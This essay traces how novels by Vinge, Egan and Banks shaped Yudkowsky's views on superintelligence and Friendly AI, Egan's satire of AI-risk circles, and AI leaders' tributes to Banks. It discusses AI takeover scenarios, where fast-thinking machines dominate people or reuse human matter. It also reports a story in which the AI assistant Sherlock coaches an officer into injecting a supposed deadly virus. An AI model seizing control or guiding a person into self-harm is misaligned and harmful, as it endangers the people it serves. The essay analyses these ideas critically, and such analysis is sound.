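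Another LessWrong reader traced the second remark, which is easy to misread, to Yudkowsky's 2001 book on Friendly AI. The reader pointed out that it concerns a passage from *Diaspora* that Yudkowsky treated as an example of what shouldn't happen. Egan influenced him partly by giving him detailed futures to argue against, but some of the influence was more direct. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, an early essay on whether minds that can rewrite themselves would get bored, Yudkowsky refers to such a mind as "ve", the pronoun Egan uses for the citizens of *Diaspora*.

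Yudkowsky came to Vinge late by the standards of the extropians. Max More, the philosopher who led the group, recorded when he read each book, and in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* he dates *True Names* to 1987, *Marooned in Realtime* to May 1989 and *A Fire Upon the Deep* to February 1993, the month before Vinge's NASA talk. When More was compiling a reading list for extropians in October 1997, Yudkowsky recommended Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Others asked for more books by Egan, one of More's favorite writers, and More was glad to add some. A contributor who signed as Avatar Polymorph (1998) judged Egan "not fully Singularity-aware" until his latest novel, presumably *Diaspora*.

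These readers of the same novels disagreed about the future. More was sure that people would build human-level AI but doubted that it would immediately become vastly smarter. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised in an online debate about Vinge's idea. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998) he answered that a machine with human understanding and a computer's speed would already be well beyond human level, as the chess champion Garry Kasparov would be if he could blink and have a million moves checked. He also wrote several times that More could be right. His attempt to settle the matter grew into a long design for a self-improving AI. The novels contain nothing like that design, but they had given both men a reason to care whether it would work.

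### "The Powers will be ethical"

In 1999 Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the future into five *future shock levels*. The lowest describes someone at ease with ordinary modern technology, and the highest, level four, covers the Singularity and "Powers", beings Vinge invented in his fiction. Yudkowsky explained in 2000 that the scale measures what a person can take in stride, so someone at level two can discuss exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair".

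Yudkowsky was sure that these beings would be good and that people couldn't imagine them. In November 1996 he wrote that humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, and that any problems after that were for the Powers to solve. Another list member called this attitude "rather Deathist", because it left everything to one's children. Yudkowsky's two beliefs are also hard to reconcile, because people can't know that a mind will behave well if they can't fathom it.

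Yudkowsky did have an argument for that confidence, which he laid out in December 1996. Most goals serve other goals. A man crosses the room to get a tissue, so that he can blow his nose and stop an itch. The last goal in the chain comes from evolution or upbringing, which doesn't justify it. A sufficiently intelligent mind, such as a Power, would question that goal too and look for one that justifies itself. Yudkowsky called this goal the Meaning of Life and expected it to be the same for every mind. Until the Power found it, the search would serve as an interim goal. He concluded that builders didn't need to install good values, and that rules like Asimov's might backfire by interfering with the search.

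The argument fails at the last goal in the chain. The man stops crossing the room if there is a tissue at hand because he still wants the tissue. But when a mind examines its deepest goal, it has no deeper one that could overrule it. The paperclip machine that Yudkowsky later imagined could agree that nobody can justify paperclips and still go on making them. The argument also didn't guarantee that people would survive. Yudkowsky wrote that if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he didn't care whether the Powers ground people up "for spare atoms".

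By September 1998 this possibility seemed more real to him. He still expected the Powers to be ethical but no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart, perhaps for efficiency. He asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater. At eighteen, he was prepared to count this replacement as a gain, and he said his commitment to the Singularity would stay much the same whether the chance of such outcomes was 0 or 90 percent.

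On the same day, he posted *List of Zone Barriers*, named after Vinge's zones. It gives fourteen reasons why superintelligences might leave a recognizable human world in place, and labels many of them with the titles of novels.

| What the superintelligences do | Novel he matched it with | His estimate in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from this universe and leave the world to humans | *Marooned in Realtime* | Moderate probability |
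| Reserve a quintillionth of their capacity for the species that made them | *Permutation City* | Low probability |
| Upgrade people, and keep their old selves running as backups | The Culture, *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *Permutation City* combined | Low probability |
| Stay at the edge of the galaxy because thought on that scale is impossible elsewhere | *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Not plausible |
| Keep arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that humans programmed | None | Very slightly plausible |

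The idea in the last row later became the center of Yudkowsky's work. In 1998 he included it mainly for completeness, calling it "totally improbable and incredibly dangerous" and warning people not to try it.

He changed his mind within about three years. The Singularity Institute began in July 2000, according to a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), and its original purpose was to bring about the Singularity. In 2001 it published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which Yudkowsky described the features an AI would need to be benevolent. He used *Friendly AI* to mean a superintelligence built so that its goals are good for humans. By then he no longer assumed that an AI would have such goals because it was intelligent, and he thought designers could influence how its psychology differed from that of humans.

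His later autobiographical essays describe a slow retreat over several years, driven by trying to work out an AI's goals in detail, and don't credit a novel with it. *Rationality Reading Group*, a LessWrong guide to those essays, summarizes his explanation of the original mistake: believing that intelligence matters more than experience or wisdom had served him well throughout childhood, so he dismissed the danger that most possible superintelligences would pose. The remark about *Diaspora* comes closest to crediting fiction, but it refers to his thinking about the Singularity in general.

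One LessWrong reader has wondered whether Yudkowsky would have come to Friendly AI several years sooner if he had first encountered the Singularity in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, with its murderous Blight, instead of in *True Names*. This seems doubtful, because he knew about the Blight by autumn 1996, within about a year of reading *True Names*, and still believed in ethical Powers for at least two more years. He thought Vinge had portrayed superintelligence badly, which would have made the novel's warning easy to dismiss.

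### Vingean uncertainty and Vingean reflection

In remarks that More reprints, Vinge compares people trying to foresee life after the Singularity to a goldfish being shown the modern world. Someone could bring Mark Twain to 1997 and explain that world to him in a day or two, but the goldfish "would remain permanently clueless". The young Yudkowsky concluded that it was pointless to think about what the Powers would do. He and other AI safety researchers later named two technical terms after Vinge, and these terms are more precise about what a weaker mind can and can't predict.

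*Vingean uncertainty* is the uncertainty a person has about an agent that is smarter than they are, at least in some field. You can't predict its exact actions, because if you could, you would be as good at the task yourself. But if you know its goal, you may be able to predict the result. Suppose a taxi driver takes you to the airport in a city you have never visited. With twenty junctions and two choices at each, there are more than a million possible routes. You have almost no idea which one the driver will choose, but you can be nearly certain of arriving at the airport.

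The prediction depends on knowing what the driver wants. If he is a kidnapper, his knowledge of the streets makes you more likely to end up where he wants you. Vingean uncertainty is therefore no help to someone who doesn't know an AI's goals, and it gives builders a reason to worry about those goals above everything else. A goldfish will never understand its owner's job, but its survival depends largely on whether the owner wants to feed it, so the goldfish comparison is less hopeless than it sounds.

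*Vingean reflection* is the corresponding problem for a machine that designs a successor smarter than itself. The machine can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general reason to trust that the successor will behave well. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares worked on this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

The problem is hard even in a simple version, where the successor acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. The first machine then has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a proof that if a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. So a consistent machine can't prove that everything provable by its own methods is true, which it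 would need to do to approve a successor that uses the same methods. It could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor would have to choose a still weaker one, and machines that were supposed to improve would lose reasoning power with every generation. Researchers have found partial ways around this.

In 1996 Yudkowsky left such questions to the Powers. The later work assumes that humans must answer some of them beforehand, because people will write the first program in the series.

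### A warning about fictional evidence

In October 2007 Yudkowsky published *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people would often start talking about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They know these stories are fiction, but they treat them as if they were known cases and then ask how reality might differ. Storytellers pick events that make a good story, whether or not they are likely. A reader who starts from those events will probably not move far enough away from them, and will give little thought to possibilities that no storyteller has used.

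Yudkowsky's own 1998 list is open to this criticism. He gave each future a rough probability and didn't take the novels on trust, but they helped determine which futures he included. He listed no novel beside the future that came to matter most to him.

*Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a LessWrong post about his 1999 scale, illustrates a related error with a small calculation. Two people estimate the chances of molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion within a century. The ignorant one gives each a 20 percent chance, while the knowledgeable one gives them 70, 8, 1 and 1 percent. Both expect 0.8 of these inventions. But if each describes only the single most likely future, the ignorant person describes a world with none of them and the knowledgeable person describes one with molecular manufacturing, and so seems much more radical. A novel also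 describes only one future, however many others its author thought possible.

Yudkowsky kept using novels after 2007, but mostly for a different purpose. In two essays from December 2008, he takes a life that Egan or Banks had imagined and asks whether anyone should want it, regardless of how likely it is. Both essays belong to *Fun Theory*, a series about what a good future would contain. The series supports his thesis that human values are complex, meaning that no single good, such as happiness, can replace all the others.

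### Peer's 162,329 table legs

*Complex Novelty* begins with a passage from *Permutation City* in which Peer, who enjoys turning table legs, has made 162,329 and hopes to reach 200,000. He also enjoyed his earlier passions, which led him to prove new results in group theory, write over three hundred comic operas and study the brain for sixty-seven years. *Permutation City* is Yudkowsky's favorite of Egan's early novels, and he finds this its most horrifying passage.

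Peer's contentment doesn't reassure Yudkowsky, because Peer edited himself to feel it. The same method would make a person love tic-tac-toe, or lie motionless on a pillow in permanent ecstasy. Yudkowsky also objects that the last table leg taught Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the earlier ones, and writes that a mind that changes so little "is scarcely experiencing time".

If a good life needs new insights, someone who lives a very long time could run out of them. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone new to it may learn that a sequence of moves can act as a single tool, or that some arrangements are impossible. They would learn less from a second cube, even a four-dimensional one. Smarter people learn faster, so it might seem that they will use up their fun sooner and that Peer's best hope is to become stupid.

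Yudkowsky answers that a chimpanzee can't learn anything from the cube. The problems worth having lie between the trivial and the impossible, and as a mind grows, it loses some at the easy end and gains others at the hard end. The number of problems a brain can represent doubles with every bit added. Even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as the square of the brain's size, he thinks there would be far more than anyone could get through before outgrowing them. He doesn't explain how to count enjoyable problems, so this is more an illustration than a calculation. Vinge had a similar hope. In an interview that More reprints, he suggested that art would be new again for early posthumans, because nothing Homer or Shakespeare did had needed more than human ability.

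Yudkowsky turns to mathematics for a supply of insights that never runs out. The *busy beaver* problem is to find the largest number of steps a program of a given size can take before it stops, excluding programs that never stop. For the simplest kind of theoretical computer, with one to four internal states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five states the answer is 47,176,870. This was still a conjecture when Yudkowsky wrote, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024. No single method can give the answer for every size, so there is always something about larger machines that earlier lessons don't cover. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and admits that studying such machines for eternity might not be much of an adventure.

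Several readers objected in the comments, and the most damaging objection was about Yudkowsky's reading of the novel. He wrote as if Peer had turned to making table legs after exhausting everything better, but one reader understood the exoself to be choosing tasks at random, so a dull one happened to follow some interesting ones. In the passage Yudkowsky quotes, Egan says only that new passions arrive at random intervals. He doesn't say how the exoself picks them, or that Peer has run out of better things to do. If the reader is right, Egan isn't claiming that a long life runs out of worthwhile things to do, and Yudkowsky spends much of the essay answering a claim Egan didn't make, though his complaint about Peer's edited contentment would still apply.

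Another reader defended the pleasure of making things and asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't carve at least four legs, to have a table. A third thought that people would one day copy insights directly from one brain to another. Only an insight that was new to everybody would then be an achievement, and inventing artificial puzzles to fill the gap would be no better than working the lathe. This objection is harder to answer than the first two, because a growing supply of problems doesn't help much if each one needs only a single solver. A fourth reader was more horrified by an eternity of proving useless theorems than by endless pleasure. That reader judged the two lives differently from Yudkowsky, and his argument gives someone who does so little reason to change their mind.

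The essay is relevant to AI because contentment is an obvious goal to give a machine. A superintelligence whose only goal was to keep people content could do to everyone what Peer's exoself does to him, and nobody would object afterward.

### Who gets to be the main character?

*Amputation of Destiny*, from December 29, 2008, discusses Banks. Yudkowsky considers the Culture the utopia to beat and thinks *The Player of Games* is a great novel. But he finds that the Culture's people face few challenges with lasting consequences, never seem to get smarter, and choose to die after four centuries instead of growing into Minds themselves. Their worst problem, he says, is that the Minds overshadow them, as Aslan, the godlike lion, overshadows the children in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. The children supposedly save Narnia from the White Witch, but Aslan does the work that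 matters, and Yudkowsky thinks the story would make more sense without him.

He then asks readers to imagine the same wealth, health and freedom as in the Culture, without any Minds to take over as main characters. If they would prefer that, the Minds are at best a necessary drawback. An imaginary opponent in the essay answers that the Minds' meddling is "mere fictional evidence" and that a better society could forbid it. Yudkowsky agrees to set the meddling aside, since his complaint would apply to perfectly behaved Minds too. He doesn't want to ban minds greater than human, either. People could grow into such minds at their own pace, and then decide together whom else to create.

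In Banks's novels, the Culture's only justification for its pleasant life is its good works. Yudkowsky thinks this justification fails, because the Culture might run out of victims to help, and because the Minds could do the good works faster on their own. In his view, either life in the Culture is worth living for its own sake or something about it needs to change.

He concluded from this that the first real superintelligence should not be a person, meaning a being with experiences of its own. He also had other reasons. An AI that models people in enough detail might create conscious beings inside its own calculations, and nobody knows how to tell which calculations those are. Building an AI that is not conscious itself looked easier to him than solving that problem. Creating a new kind of conscious mind also could not be undone. His further reason, drawn from the Culture, was that whoever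 built such a mind would be deciding for everyone alive that humans no longer have the leading role. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not do this on his own authority. In the same spirit, he had proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, under which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, rather than on answers supplied by its programmers.

Ten years earlier he had been willing to see humanity die in creating something greater. Now he wanted the future to begin "with concern for the living", and he rejected the argument that six billion people matter little compared with everyone who might come after them.

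The best objection in the comments is that removing the Minds only postpones the problem. Yudkowsky proposes that people grow at a suitable pace but doesn't say whose pace, and among six billion people, at least one will want to become a Mind immediately. If the AI allows it, everyone else will still have to live alongside a Mind. If it doesn't, it is holding one person back because others aren't ready, which the commenter called "an odd moral stance".

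Another reader argued that humans need the Minds, since people who seek glory by force have brought down one civilization after another. The reader also thought that Minds would keep humans around for economic reasons, just as two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. A reply objected that a Mind could produce more by using the matter in a human to build another Mind, which countries can't do to each other. In its example, a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. Two Minds can then produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human can produce only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. If this is right, trade won't protect people from a superintelligence that doesn't already care about them.

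An unconscious machine can take over just as thoroughly as a conscious one, a weakness that these comments don't mention. Caroline's life under Prime Intellect would be no less empty if she learned that the machine had no experiences. She has nothing to do that matters, and the machine would have to hold back for that to change. Leaving out consciousness does ensure that the first superintelligence has no interests of its own to weigh against human ones, and that people could later change it or switch it off without harming anyone. That is a substantial advantage, but it helps the people of the Culture less than the essay suggests.

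The idea of a main character also comes from fiction. Readers of Banks notice that the Minds overshadow the humans partly because a novel needs a hero whose choices affect the plot. Most people alive today have very little influence on history, but many find their lives worthwhile. Yudkowsky could reply that humanity as a whole still decides where it is going, even if hardly anyone can see their own part in it, and that the Culture's humans have lost that power.

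## Greg Egan's dispute with readers who worry about AI

Yudkowsky has called *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written, but Egan doesn't return the admiration. Since 2008 he has used blog comments, an interview, a novel and a short story to criticize people who expect superintelligence. He doubts that any mind could surpass a human one except in speed and memory. He thinks people who worry about AI multiply invented probabilities by enormous stakes. He also believes their movement flatters its followers and takes their money.

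### Is anything above general intelligence?

In April 2008 the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford asked on his blog whether the word "transhumanism" had too many negative associations, and Egan joined an argument that ran to 185 comments. Egan does not defend human nature as it stands, and has said elsewhere that he expects conscious AI in his lifetime and that immortality for everyone might be nice. But he didn't believe that AIs would leave people behind. One critic thought he was assuming that people could always keep up with an AI by using non-conscious software.

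Blackford also interviewed Egan that year for the magazine *Aurealis*, and posted an excerpt on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He asked about the blows that science has dealt to human pride since Copernicus, and Egan used an idea from computer science to explain why he thought the process had a limit. A computer is *Turing complete* if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, and a few basic operations are enough for this. Egan's 1988 Amiga could therefore do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to events in real time, if he was willing to keep swapping floppy disks. He suspected that minds are similar, and that any being capable of abstract reasoning already has all the basic mental tools it needs. He thought that with patience and "a very large notebook", people could understand whatever billion-year-old aliens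 had to say.

Egan had already used this idea in his novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002). According to *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, a LessWrong essay about one of his later stories, the novel mentions in passing, as an established result, that nothing surpasses human general intelligence except in speed and memory.

Egan's claim applies only to minds above a certain threshold, so it doesn't imply, as one of Blackford's readers objected, that earthworms should be able to understand us because they have neurons too. Egan could place earthworms below that threshold, just as a simple pocket calculator isn't Turing complete, however long it runs. Whether there is another threshold above ours is a harder question. Computer scientists have good reasons to think there isn't one for computers, but Egan's only argument that the same is true of minds is the analogy with computers.

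Another reader mentioned two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. They run on the same hardware, but Rybka's rating is about 400 points higher, so it should score about ten of every eleven points against Chessmaster. A better-organized mind can evidently win nearly all the time without more speed or memory. Egan could answer that the computer running Chessmaster could run Rybka instead. That is true, but it doesn't make Chessmaster play any better, and it's unclear whether a human mind is more like the computer or the program.

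Egan's own fiction suggests a problem with the notebook argument. Suppose someone used a notebook to work through an alien's thoughts by hand, one tiny calculation at a time. The dust theory in *Permutation City* assumes that a pattern of information is conscious whatever carries it. If so, the calculations would give rise to an alien who understood everything, while the person doing the arithmetic might understand none of it.

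Even if Egan is right about what people can understand, machines could still dominate them. An AI might think millions of times faster than a person, copy itself as soon as it learned something, and coordinate with its copies better than any human organization. It might also match the best human in every field at once. The Industrial Revolution gave some countries a decisive advantage over others without changing anyone's brain. *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"* gives the example of *Diaspora*, whose fast-thinking citizens could surely have destroyed the fleshers in a war. When Egan compared his two computers, he made an exception for real-time events, which include wars. People with good enough software might keep up, but they would need the right tools at every dangerous moment, and someone thinking at human speed would still have to decide how to use them.

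In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about sixteen years to read it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines, which would take nearly a month to read at the same pace.

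The proof shows that an AI, with some human guidance, can do mathematics that had defeated people for more than 150 years. It doesn't refute Egan's claim about understanding, because a patient person could check every line, and he never said this would be quick. It doesn't confirm the claim either, because a person could check every line without seeing why the proof works, and other minds might have ideas that no one could write out in this way. But it suggests that the claim offers little protection, because someone who needs a month to follow even the short version of a rival's reasoning will struggle to compete.

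Egan's doubts about the technology itself have held up less well. He complained on his website that Google had put his biography next to a photograph of another Greg Egan, an engineering professor at Monash University. That complaint was fair, but he also called it laughable that Google's AI would ever make sense of information on the web, and by 2024 readers were pointing out that it already did.

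### The satire in *Zendegi*

io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence* reported, before *Zendegi* came out in 2010, that Egan thought AI might be further away than people believed, and that this might be a good thing. The novel combines brain mapping and virtual reality with the Iranian democracy movement. As Letson (2010) explains in *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan*, it takes place in Iran in 2012 and in 2027 and 2028, while a popular uprising challenges and then topples the country's rulers. The main characters are Martin, a journalist who leaves Australia to cover the unrest, and Nasim, an Iranian exile who works on mapping the brain. When Martin learns that he is dying, he wants her to make software modeled on him that can help bring up his son.

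People who expect superintelligence have smaller, comic roles. Nate Caplan turns up at Nasim's door, tells her his IQ is 160, and offers half a million dollars to be the first person she uploads. As she pushes the door shut, he pants that she can always reach him through his blog, Overpowering Falsehood. The name is an obvious reference to Overcoming Bias, the blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started. A reviewer quoted in *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* says readers are probably meant to compare Caplan, who wants to save himself, with Martin, who is thinking of his child.

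Several of these scenes appear at length in a forum post, *Greg Egan's 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists*. In one, a billionaire named Churchland says he may give his fortune to the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project. He had earlier believed people who promised that he would soon live on as software. The Project now tells him it will build an AI that can design a better AI, which will design a better one still, until a godlike being emerges within weeks or even hours. Churchland expects this being to abolish war and death, and probably to dismantle most of the solar system for materials. He also asks his audience to imagine the superintelligence that Al Qaeda would create if it built one first.

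Fifteen years later, the Project promises a "Class Three Emergent Godlet" within five years. An interviewer asks how anyone can be sure it will be good. Esch, who speaks for the Project, replies that each godlet is "by definition" more intelligent and more benign than the last. Churchland dies without becoming immortal, and his five billion dollars have paid only for padded salaries and empty talk.

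Esch's answer is a good joke about a real mistake. Yudkowsky made that mistake as a teenager, when he trusted the Powers to be ethical, but he had dropped the assumption by 2001, so Egan was mocking it nine years too late. Egan's joke about the deadline is fairer, since the Project has had fifteen years and still needs five more.

The reviewer found the satire "a bit feeble", judging Egan too nice to be nasty and not accurate enough to be a good mimic. A LessWrong reader was puzzled because many of the people Egan was mocking shared one of the novel's own concerns, that making minds out of scans of human brains could go morally wrong.

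### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

In 2011 the mathematical physicist John Baez discussed Yudkowsky's ideas on his blog, and Egan commented that it was a shame Baez had given them so much attention. Egan accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of making up probabilities for extremely unlikely events, then adjusting the numbers until their own projects looked like the best use of anyone's time or money. He thought the chance to save the universe appealed to people's vanity, and that some couldn't resist it.

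Egan's objection is about expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donation has one chance in a billion of saving a trillion future lives. Its expected value is a thousand lives, more than that of a charity that would certainly save ten people with the same money. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected value falls to a single life and the ordinary charity is the better choice. Nobody has evidence to show which guess is closer to the truth, so the result depends on which number someone chose. Baez agreed that this is a very unstable way to make decisions. One LessWrong reader who considered Friendly AI the most important cause also thought Egan was partly right, and wanted a limit on what people do because of a chain of logic.

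Other readers denied that the probability is tiny. One pointed out that yearly risks accumulate, so a 1 percent chance each year becomes about 63 percent over a century. But the yearly figure is also a guess, and the calculation can't persuade someone who puts it at one in a billion. It only shows that a modest yearly risk is enough to justify concern, without counting trillions of future people. Egan's objection is strong against anyone who admits that the danger is remote and relies on the stakes to make up for it, but it has little force against someone who thinks an AI takeover is quite likely.

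In a later comment, Egan wrote that Yudkowsky's arguments about AI and the arguments against them were all appeals to intuition. This candid admission weakens his own case, because if nobody can support a numerical probability, he can't support "immensely unlikely" either. He could still say that people making extraordinary claims should provide the evidence, and that nobody has to spend a lifetime proving them wrong. He planned to get on with his day job and, when he had time, return to helping refugees.

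Egan had joked about the same kind of reasoning in his story "Crystal Nights" (2008). Pascal's wager is the argument that you should believe in God, however unlikely he seems, because the reward could be infinite. A character in the story says the modern version is to suck up to as many transhumanists as possible, in case one of them turns into God. A comment quoting this line became one of the most popular on LessWrong.

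### "Death and the Gorgon"

Egan's story "Death and the Gorgon" appeared in the January/February 2024 issue of *Asimov's*. Beth, a sheriff in a small Colorado town, investigates the destruction of a vault in an old mine, where a company had frozen about a hundred human heads in the hope that someone would one day revive them. Many of the dead had won free places in a lottery for terminally ill people, run by Optimized Giving, a charity that works to protect humanity's long-term future. Beth and an FBI colleague come to suspect that the winners earned their places by committing murders for organized crime, and that a rival gang wrecked the vault in revenge.

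Optimized Giving is a caricature of *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and especially of its members who give great weight to the distant future. *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, written by someone who belongs to the same circles and thinks they deserve some satire, finds much of the portrait recognizable. A professor in the story says that the charity considers any delay in colonizing space equivalent to murdering everyone who will now never exist. This is an unkind but recognizable summary of a paper by Bostrom, though Bostrom concluded that making sure colonization happens at all matters more than making it happen quickly.

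The murders are invented, but the essayist sees a parallel in the money that effective altruist organizations took from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX turned out to be a fraud. The charities he supported didn't know about the fraud, just as most members of Optimized Giving presumably don't know about the killings. The FTX case is the best support for Egan's complaint about money, and it gives outsiders a good reason not to trust such a movement's claims without checking them. It isn't evidence about AI, because a fraudster can fund people whose arguments are sound.

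The essayist's main criticism is that Egan dismisses ideas without answering them. In one passage, a bright teenager named Anna loses her skepticism on internet forums, worn down by peer pressure and slogans. The narrator calls the ideas she reads about, such as AIs conquering the world and the universe being a simulation, "stale clichés from fifty-year-old science fiction". But an idea isn't false just because novelists have used it. Dismissing an idea for that reason is the reverse of the mistake Yudkowsky had warned about, which is treating stories as evidence for what AI will do. The essayist concedes that counterarguments would take up a lot of space in a story without advancing it.

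In her one real argument, Beth compares people who think they control how much happiness there will be in the next trillion years to a child who hopes to break the laws of relativity by twirling a rope millions of miles long. If a rope a million miles long turned once every thirty seconds, its far end would have to move faster than light. But the child's pull would travel slowly along the rope, and the far end would hardly move. Similarly, what a charity does today may have almost no effect on the distant future. One reader thought this was Egan's real point, and that Beth could accept that AI might be dangerous one day while denying that anyone can do much about it now. The argument depends on the danger being far away, though, and it works better against plans to steer the future than against attempts to prevent extinction, since extinction would change the distant future even if other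 present actions hardly would.

The story also features Sherlock, an AI assistant for police officers that resembles a language model. Beth's deputy, Ken, adores Sherlock and treats it as a partner who would take a bullet for him. He goes undercover as a candidate for the lottery under the screen name DarkCardinal, and Sherlock tells him what to say. Another of the false identities is "ZonesOfOught", a pun on Vinge's zones of thought. When the charity tests Ken's loyalty by telling him to inject what it says is a deadly virus, Sherlock tells him that DarkCardinal would think it over and then do it, and Ken puts the needle in his arm.

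Sherlock answers the question correctly, but without any real understanding of what will happen if Ken acts on the answer. A reader objected that you could correctly predict that a cult member would drink poison and still be a good friend to the person who asked. But a good friend would notice that this person was holding the needle. The scene requires no superintelligence, only someone who trusts a machine too much, and it is a more serious warning about AI than anything in *Zendegi*.

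Beth, however, ends the story by mocking "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent", where "they" are computers. The essayist finds this odd from a novelist who has written about software minds that carry out engineering on an astronomical scale and artificial minds that defy their creators' wishes. They also note that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other eminent academics have signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures make it harder to treat the belief as the mark of a cult, though they don't prove that the risk is real.

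Egan doesn't seem to want a reconciliation. When someone on Twitter said it was funny that the LessWrong crowd liked his books, he replied that some of them still liked the "early, funny ones", which he wrote before there was a cult to mock.

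## What AI laboratory heads and risk researchers say they took from these books

Egan has been able to answer his admirers, but Banks died in 2013, before the best-known tributes from powerful readers. These came from Mark Zuckerberg in 2015, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis in 2018, and Dario Amodei in 2024. Most are only a phrase or two long, but critics have drawn large conclusions from them about what the people building AI want.

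Some readers recall how a book affected them, while others use it in an argument, describe themselves as followers of its author, or name a company after it. Any of these can show that a reader likes the book, but only recollection directly addresses the harder question of whether it changed what he believes or does.

### Novels as illustrations

In *The best books on Big History*, Henderson asked the philosopher Toby Ord in June 2021 for books about history on the scale of the Earth and the universe. Ord is the author of *The Precipice*, about catastrophes that could destroy humanity's future. He picked four works of nonfiction and *Diaspora*, which he called "the deepest account I've seen of how much the human condition could change".

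Ord is interested in how digital life removes old problems and creates new ones. In the polises, he says, the laws of physics rule out violent crime, but citizens have to find meaning in lives of ease and keep a sense of self over millions of subjective years. He calls them people and describes the book as a sketch of how strange humanity's long-term future could be, so he seems to treat absorption as a way for humanity to continue. He doesn't mention what happens to the fleshers, although his own book is about extinction.

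Ord says that *Diaspora* isn't a prediction, and he doesn't say that it changed his mind about anything. He says that Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot*, another of his five choices, made a great impression on him. In the same interview he discusses his estimate that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, has about a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He bases his estimates on a decade of research and conversations with experts, and describes this one as something like the average among his peers. *Diaspora* may have widened his sense of what could happen, but nothing he says suggests that it affected how likely he thinks disaster is.

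Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses *The Player of Games* in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), his essay on the good that AI could bring. The novel's hero, Gurgeh, travels to a cruel empire that chooses its rulers through a complicated game, and beats the emperor at it. Amodei concludes, in a line that Boucher and McAvan quote, that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy". They paraphrase him as expecting AI to speed up a shift toward democracy, the rule of law and the Enlightenment.

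The novel illustrates this hope well, because Gurgeh wins at a game that the empire designed to reward ruthlessness. But it can't be evidence for the hope, since Banks decided who would win. The plot doesn't quite support the lesson either. The Culture's machines manipulate Gurgeh into making the trip, and a disguised drone kills the emperor by reflecting a shot meant for Gurgeh. Boucher and McAvan describe the killing as "effectively a murder while cheating at the sacred game". The Culture's values may help it win, but so do its far better machines and its willingness to deceive. The Culture also has no laws, so it is a poor example of the rule of law.

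Amodei's remark is more informative than most because he states the lesson he sees in *The Player of Games*, and anyone can check it against the book. But he may not have learned it there. Someone who already believed that cooperation wins in the end would enjoy the novel and think of it when he needed an example.

### What Hassabis remembers

Hassabis, who cofounded DeepMind in 2010 and still runs it as part of Google, praised Banks in a social media post in April 2018, on the company's podcast in September 2020 and in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in July 2023, according to Boucher and McAvan. He has called the Culture series "brilliant" and "formative", singled out *Consider Phlebas* and *The Player of Games*, and said the series is the best picture of life after *artificial general intelligence*, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. On the podcast he said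 the books show what the universe might be like once people have built AI and live alongside it.

The word "formative" is the only indication in these remarks that Banks influenced Hassabis. The dates allow for that influence, since Hassabis said in 2026 that he had been pursuing the same mission for more than thirty years, and the two novels he singled out were published in 1987 and 1988. But "formative" could mean that the books led him to AI, made him more hopeful about a plan he already had, or simply mattered to him when he was young.

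Hassabis credits other influences in more recent accounts. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces, he says he probably read too much science fiction as a teenager. The only book he then names is *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which isn't fiction and which Yudkowsky also used to recommend. He adds biographies of the computing pioneer Alan Turing and the physicist Richard Feynman. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he says that chess got him thinking about how the brain works, while physics and astronomy drew him to the big questions he wanted AI to help answer. Neither account contradicts what he said about Banks, since people mention different influences to different audiences, but they make it hard to give the Culture a large share of the credit.

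*Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says that Hassabis identifies powerfully with Ender Wiggin, the gifted boy in Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985) whom adults train through games to fight an alien species. Like Gurgeh, Ender is brilliant at games, and Hassabis was a chess prodigy who went on to design video games. He may like these books because he already resembled their heroes when he read them.

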